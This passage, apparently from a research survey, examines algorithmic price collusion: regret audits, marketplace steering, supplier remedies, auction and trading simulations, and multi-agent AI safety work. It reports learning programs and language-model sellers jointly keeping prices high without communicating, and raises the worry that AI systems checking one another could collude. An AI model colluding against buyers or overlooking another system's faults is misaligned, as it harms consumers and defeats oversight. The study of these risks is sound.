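Even when costs are known, the regulator must set a very strict limit on regret. If both sellers in the standard market charge 1.60, their profit gain is 43 percent, but each could raise its profit by only about 1.9 percent by undercutting the other. A regulator that tolerated regret of 2 percent of profit would pass both.

The audit can also fail a seller that is merely incompetent. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are readily available and a firm has little reason to use a bad one.

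### Limits on what programs can see

A regulator could restrict the data a program uses instead of testing its behaviour. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports such restrictions, which Ezrachi and Stucke have also proposed. The paper finds that when sellers update their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on what information the programs can respond to.

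Other experiments suggest that hiding rivals' prices would be an unreliable remedy. Doing so lowered prices in one study of language models, but Q-learning programs that saw only the market price still achieved a profit gain of 76 percent. Programs that ignore their rivals can also settle on high prices by mistake.

A much broader ban would cover all information that programs might reveal to one another through their behaviour. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such a ban would also exclude programs that compete well. Their proof uses a learner that must choose among three actions:

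| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the rounds | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Second half of the rounds | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No single action earns more than 0 on average over all rounds. A learner without swap regret earns at least 0.25, because it must choose action 1 in the first half and switch to action 2 soon enough in the second. It can switch in time only by using information about what has changed. In a market, that change may be another program's behaviour, so each program learns something useful from the other even when neither is colluding.

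The paper proves this for a broad class of algorithms that change their behaviour gradually, but the proof uses games built for the purpose, which may not resemble ordinary markets. The result is a good argument against banning all implicit exchange of information, but a weaker one against narrower rules, such as a ban on pooling competitors' confidential data. The paper also favours closer scrutiny of shared suppliers.

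### Marketplaces that steer buyers

An online marketplace can make undercutting more profitable by showing buyers the cheaper seller. It already has the sellers' prices and doesn't need to prove that anyone colluded.

In the standard market, a seller gains at most 0.03 by undercutting a price of 1.78. If the marketplace shows each buyer only the cheapest seller, and picks one at random when prices are equal, each seller earns about 0.28 when all charge 1.78. A seller that cuts its price to 1.77 gets all the buyers and earns 0.55, an immediate gain of about 0.27.

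A patient seller may still keep its price high if it expects a price cut to start a long price war. The marketplace could reduce that threat by letting a seller that cuts its price keep its prominent position for a while, as long as its price stays low. A rival that retaliated would then win back few buyers.

In a 2023 paper, Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied steering rules in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers. Their simulations suggest that steering can benefit both buyers and the marketplace, but that this may require rules based on sellers' past behaviour. Such rules may treat two sellers differently even if they charge the same price today.

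Steering hurts buyers if prices don't fall. At a price of 1.78, 17 percent of buyers purchase nothing when both products are visible, but 29 percent purchase nothing when only one is, because some of them wanted the other product. Amazon's Buybox already favours cheap offers, yet some sellers use resetting software to push prices back up. A marketplace that earns a commission on each sale may also not want the lowest possible prices.

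### Software that serves several rivals

Harrington distinguishes price increases that an algorithm supplier makes on its own initiative from price-fixing agreements and agreements to exchange information. *A Remedy for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms*, a December 2025 working paper by Harrington and Samuel Weinstein, addresses these supplier-initiated increases. A remedy for them has to target the supplier's design, because the customers may not have agreed to anything.

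An auditor can examine that design by applying Harrington's test for unlawful agreements to the program itself. The auditor runs the supplier's program repeatedly, holding demand conditions fixed while changing the share of competitors that use it. For example, the program might recommend $150 for a hotel room when no rivals use it and $165 when half of them do. If recommended prices rise with adoption under many different demand conditions, the supplier has probably designed the program to coordinate its customers' prices.

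Plaintiffs in a lawsuit could perform this audit only after a court ordered the supplier to disclose its program. A regulator that wanted to act without evidence of an agreement would need its own right of access. A supplier might pass the audit by removing the adoption rate from the program's inputs, while the program still detected other customers from how their prices responded.

Rules for suppliers would not cover firms that build their own programs. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2020 survey by the Dutch competition authority in which 80 percent of firms with pricing algorithms had developed them internally.

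### The case against new rules

ICLE argues that existing competition law is adequate. It sees no reason to treat monitoring public prices differently when software does it faster, and it endorses Ohlhausen's test of whether "a guy named Bob" could lawfully do what the software does.

The regret audit would fail that test. If two sellers in the standard market match each other's price of 1.92, each could earn 22 percent more for one period by undercutting, so both would have high regret. Bob could lawfully match that price because he expected a price war if he didn't. A seller using a program would have to give up the profit from matching or have Bob set prices again.

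Supporters can reply that the law tolerates Bob's conduct mainly because courts have no workable way to forbid it. If a regulator can measure a program's missed profit but not Bob's reasoning, treating the two differently is defensible. Hartline and colleagues also point out that any seller can comply whatever its rivals do, because the audit allows it to choose the most profitable price given their prices.

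The second objection is that buyers might lose some of the benefits of pricing software, which can help fill empty seats and hotel rooms. ICLE notes that cloud services have given smaller firms access to tools once limited to large ones. Compliance costs could discourage these firms from using them. Hartline and colleagues consider the burden of their audit small, because a good program needs only some extra experiments and a log. That is plausible for a large online retailer, but a small shop could keep the same log for decades without collecting enough data to pass, so a general requirement would favour its larger competitors.

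ICLE also warns against exaggerating the risks. It argues that algorithms amplify existing market conditions, so they may help sellers coordinate where sellers are few and entry is difficult, but usually intensify competition elsewhere. This is a good reason to limit new rules to concentrated markets, but a less convincing reason to have no new rules, since buyers in those markets are most likely to pay more.

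Opponents of new rules are right that the field evidence is thin. One reason is that firms don't have to disclose what software they use or how it sets prices. A regulator could begin by requiring large sellers in concentrated markets to keep the logs that an audit needs, without penalising anyone for high regret. This would cost less than a full audit regime and would help show whether one is needed.

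## What the cases show about harm between separately owned agents

Pricing software has raised prices in several ways, but only some are evidence that agents can jointly cause harm while each serves its own principal. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Software | Source of the strategy | Punishment of price cuts | Communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning sellers (Calvano and colleagues) | Separate | Learned | Yes | None | Simulation |
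| Sellers with correlated experiments (Hansen and colleagues) | Separate | Learned | No | None | Simulation |
| Language-model sellers (Fish and colleagues; Lee) | Separate | Model and prompt | Weak | None | Simulation |
| Simulated vending machines (Andon Labs) | Separate | Model and prompt | Unclear | Emails | Simulation |
| German petrol stations (Assad and colleagues) | Unknown | Probably learned | Unclear | None known | Field data |
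| Amazon sellers that reset prices (Musolff) | Separate settings | Programmed | No | None | Field data |
| Online retailers with different pricing speeds (Brown and MacKay) | Separate | Probably programmed | Automatic responses | None | Field data and a model |
| Project Nessie | Separate | Designed by Amazon | Not alleged | None | FTC's allegations |
| Atlantic City hotels | Shared | Supplier's program | Not alleged | Through the supplier | Guests' allegations |
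| RealPage landlords | Shared | Supplier's program | Not alleged | Through the supplier | Allegations, partly settled |
| Lithuanian travel agencies | Shared | Programmed | No | Supplier's messages | Official findings |
| Poster sellers | Separate | Programmed | No | Direct agreement | Official findings |

In the most relevant cases, separate programs learned their strategies without exchanging messages, and nearly all of these cases are simulations. The German petrol stations may be a real example, but the researchers couldn't see which programs the stations used. The legal cases all involve a shared supplier, an agreement or a program that a firm allegedly designed to raise prices. This is partly because the law gives regulators little reason to sue sellers that never agreed on anything, so court records would contain few examples of independent learning even if it were common.

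### The argument in steps

The argument from pricing software to a more general risk has five steps:

1. Each agent pursues the goal its principal gave it.
2. No principal plans the joint outcome.
3. The joint outcome harms someone, in this case buyers.
4. The harm arises only when several such agents operate together.
5. Checking each agent alone can therefore miss the harm.

The 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues is the best evidence that harm can arise without incompetence or planning. Their Q-learning programs captured almost all of the profit available to them, and nobody had instructed them to keep prices high. Correlated experiments are weaker evidence, because a seller that misjudges demand isn't serving its principal well. The resetting sellers on Amazon are a mixed case, because one of the two owners does want higher prices.

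We can calculate what buyers lose in the standard market. Consumer surplus equals

μ × ln(1 + e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ))

per potential buyer. It falls from 0.715 when both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.47 to 0.440 when both charge 1.78, a common result for the Q-learning programs. The sellers' combined profit rises from 0.446 to 0.646. Buyers therefore lose about $1.37 for every extra dollar the sellers earn, because some of them stop buying a product that is worth more to them than it costs to make.

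Several findings indicate that the harm depends on which agents compete with each other. Margins at German petrol stations rose where every local station had adopted pricing software, but not where only some had. In Lee's markets of four sellers, each run by a language model, two Claude sellers and two Gemini sellers came close to monopoly profits, but two Claude sellers and two GPT sellers earned slightly less than they would have under competition. A test of Claude alone could not have predicted both results.

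A firm could easily approve a program that later helps keep prices high. GPT-4 passed Fish and colleagues' monopoly test, then kept prices high when competing against a copy of itself.

An evaluator testing for collusion has to take other agents' reactions into account, but doesn't necessarily need access to every firm's program. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that single-agent safety evaluations can't predict collusion, which is true of tests that leave out other agents. But an evaluator could reveal a punishment strategy by running one program against a scripted rival that cuts its price. The regret audit that Hartline and colleagues propose also needs only one seller's records, as long as they come from a market with real competitors.

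### Low bids in auctions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders kept their bids far below the competitive level in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid. Two bidders competed repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them, choosing among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Competitive bidders would both bid 0.95 in either format. The programs had no memory of earlier auctions, so they couldn't punish each other.

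The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. Once the programs had settled, the seller's average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions. Each bidder therefore earned about 0.38 per first-price auction instead of the competitive 0.025. In this case the agents belong to the buyers, and the seller bears the loss.

Suppose both programs bid 0.20 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. If one tries 0.25, it wins every auction and earns 0.75, while the other earns nothing and starts trying other bids. Once both bid 0.25, each earns only 0.375, less than it earned at 0.20, so both tend to return to the lower bid. This resembles the coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found in pricing. In a second-price auction, the winner gains nothing by lowering its bid towards its rival's, so this downward pressure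 is missing.

Bids in first-price auctions also stayed low when the programs kept experimenting at a constant rate for 100 million auctions, so the cause was not simply that they stopped exploring too soon. But the programs could have bid better. Against a rival that always bids 0.25, a bidder should bid 0.30 and win every time. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that competent agents cause harm, but it is good evidence that the rules under which agents interact can determine the outcome.

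The auctioneer can largely restore competition by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Each program can then update its estimate for every bid after each auction, and in the simulations this brought revenue close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. An auctioneer has a reason to make this change because low bids reduce its revenue, whereas shoppers who overpay usually can't change the rules of the market.

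### Cautious trading in securities

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a financial market. In each period, only two speculators learn the true value of a short-lived asset before deciding how much to trade. Noise traders buy or sell at random. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of these orders, but not who placed them. Another group of investors responds to the price but ignores news about the asset's value.

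When either of two speculators buys an undervalued asset, its price rises and both make less profit per share. In a simplified example without noise, the asset is worth $12 more than the market expected, and each share the speculators buy raises the price by 1 cent.

| | Shares each speculator buys | Price increase | Profit of each speculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 400 | $8 | $1,600 |
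| Highest joint profit | 300 | $6 | $1,800 |

If one speculator buys 300 shares, the other earns most by buying 450. This raises its profit to $2,025 and lowers the first speculator's to $1,350. Each is therefore tempted to trade more, much as a seller is tempted to undercut a high price. Collusion also makes the price less informative. The price moves two thirds of the way to the asset's true value when the speculators compete, but only halfway when they maximise their joint profit.

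Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program saw the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. The programs couldn't communicate, but they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than competitive speculators would. How they learned to do this depended on the market.

When there is little noise trading and many investors respond only to the price, the price reveals how aggressively the speculators traded. The programs trade cautiously after a moderate price change, but after a strong one they trade aggressively for a while, which lowers their profits, and then return to caution. This resembles the price wars in Calzolari and colleagues' simulated market, where sellers saw only the market price.

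In other markets, the programs can't reliably infer why the price moved, but a learning error can still make them trade cautiously. Suppose a program buys heavily when noise traders happen to be buying too. The price overshoots and the program loses a lot of money. It then avoids heavy trading, so it doesn't get the results that would show the loss was bad luck. A lucky gain has less lasting influence because the program repeats the trade and corrects its estimate. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues might not call it collusion.

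In both kinds of market, more collusion went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity (trades moved the price more). Less noise trading strengthened collusion sustained by punishment but weakened collusion caused by the learning error. A regulator therefore couldn't count on preventing both kinds of collusion by changing the amount of noise trading.

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton researchers say there was none. His objection to the word is reasonable, but it doesn't make the resulting prices any more accurate.

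How long the programs took to learn is a more serious problem. They needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade per second on an exchange open for 6.5 hours a day, that would take from three years to more than 8,000. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets first. But the experiments with Q-learning sellers showed that programs trained in advance may not collude with unfamiliar rivals.

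Other research suggests that the problem isn't limited to speculators or to Q-learning. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes a simulation by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers used deep reinforcement learning. The gap between their buying and selling prices settled above the competitive level. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that traders using the same model or similar training data may make the same mistakes. Markets can often cope with independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but shared mistakes may not cancel out.

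### How AI safety researchers use the example

Much AI safety research studies whether one AI system does what one person wants. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call this "single/single delegation" and argue that it is too narrow. They contrast it with "multi/multi delegation", in which several people or institutions rely on several AI systems. A company can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough, so two shops, each with its own pricing program, are a small example of multi/multi delegation.

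Critch and Krueger expect powerful AI to spread quickly because its creators can profit by selling copies and other research groups will want to reproduce it. They leave open whether people could coordinate its use without special technical preparation. Their hopeful precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned ozone-damaging chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. They also cite a warning, the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to competing firms' trading algorithms. Collusion between pricing programs may be harder to notice than a crash, and the programs' owners have less reason to stop it.

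*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on pricing. It divides failures between agents into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although they should compete. It calls markets the "quintessential case" of collusion among agents whose interests partly conflict. It also argues that aligning each system with its principal's values isn't enough to make several systems safe together.

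Their real-world example is the German petrol market, where they say the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. *The ghost cartel* (Candelon, 2026) also says the German data indicate that algorithms learn to collude in practice. Both claims go further than the evidence, because the researchers never observed the algorithms and neighbouring stations may have shared a supplier.

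An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows more directly how agents that work well separately can fail together. They trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule that drivers move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained models. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so testing only models with the same training could miss the problem.

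Hammond and colleagues also worry about collusion in safety schemes that use one AI system to check another. The pricing experiments partly support this worry by showing that programs can learn to cooperate without exchanging messages. But a seller profits directly when its rivals keep prices high, and a checking system would need a similar incentive to overlook another system's mistakes.

Research in 2026 has paid more attention to controlling groups of agents. *Institutional AI* cites work by Bisconti and colleagues on how collective risks can arise even when each agent follows the rules that apply to it, and a 2026 survey by Idowu and colleagues of how human institutions fight collusion, for example with audits, penalties and leniency for informants. Leniency may work poorly for learning programs, because it relies on cartel members knowing about the cartel, and the programs' owners may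 not know of any collusion to report. Idowu and colleagues also note that harmful collusion is hard to separate from beneficial cooperation. For example, a rule that stopped agents from adapting to one another could prevent price-fixing, but it could also stop self-driving cars from learning to yield to the same side.

### Objections

When pricing algorithms collude, delegation largely succeeds for the sellers, who profit while outsiders bear the cost, whereas everyone loses in the driving experiment. This matters for safety because if we judge agents only by whether they serve their principals, we will approve of those that do so by overcharging others. The sellers don't always gain, though. Some of Lee's Gemini sellers kept their prices so high that both they and their buyers were worse off than under competition.

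Some critics would hold designers responsible, because they choose the learning rule, the data and the instructions. This argument is strong when one supplier writes a program for several rivals. It is weaker when two firms choose their programs independently, because neither controls the combination, and the same program may compete with one rival and collude with another. The designers of the bidding programs didn't plan the low bids, though a different learning rule with better information would have prevented them.

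Designers can still be at fault if they know what their program does and keep using it. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent's developer and user may both avoid liability for harm that they didn't intend and couldn't reasonably have expected. Publicity about these experiments makes it harder to argue that the harm was unexpected, although knowledge alone probably doesn't make tacit collusion illegal.

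People also collude tacitly, as petrol stations in Perth did without learning software. In some laboratory experiments, groups of people have matched the Q-learning programs, although Dou and colleagues say the prevailing view is that communication is important for people to sustain collusion. The better comparison is between similar markets with and without software, and the German study provides some evidence that software can raise margins. Even if software were no better at colluding than people, separate checks could miss collusion that depends on how sellers react to each other.

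Interaction between programs does not always cause harm, and it can benefit buyers. Market prices on Amazon fell after sellers adopted repricing software, and the bidding programs competed fully in second-price auctions. Better learning could also make collusion harder in some cases, according to *Algorithmic collusion*, although some of the advanced programs that Frick tested did learn to collude. But an evaluator who tests a program alone still can't tell whether prices will rise or fall when it competes with its rivals.

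It is much harder to argue from overcharging to catastrophe. Overcharging is limited because buyers leave if prices rise too far, and a firm can switch off its program. A catastrophe would require agents that control something far more important, and damage that people can't stop or reverse in time. On these conditions, the pricing cases provide only some evidence that people may notice harm late. German petrol stations adopted the software mostly in 2017, but researchers didn't publish estimates of its effect until 2020, even though every price was public.

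Critch and Krueger argue that humanity couldn't survive most possible future states of the Earth, so an AI system powerful enough to transform the planet beyond human control would probably be deadly unless people had worked to make it safe. They also describe how such a system could arise without any one group being responsible. In their scenario, one group deploys a system that lacks a crucial ability, another publishes an algorithm, and the first group's system uses that algorithm to acquire the ability.

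Pricing programs resemble this scenario because the result depends on decisions by several developers, none of whom has to intend it. But the pricing cases provide almost no evidence about whether anyone will build such powerful systems or how likely those systems would be to kill people. Hammond and colleagues likewise describe their own examples as "at a more modest scale" than the catastrophes that Critch and others discuss.
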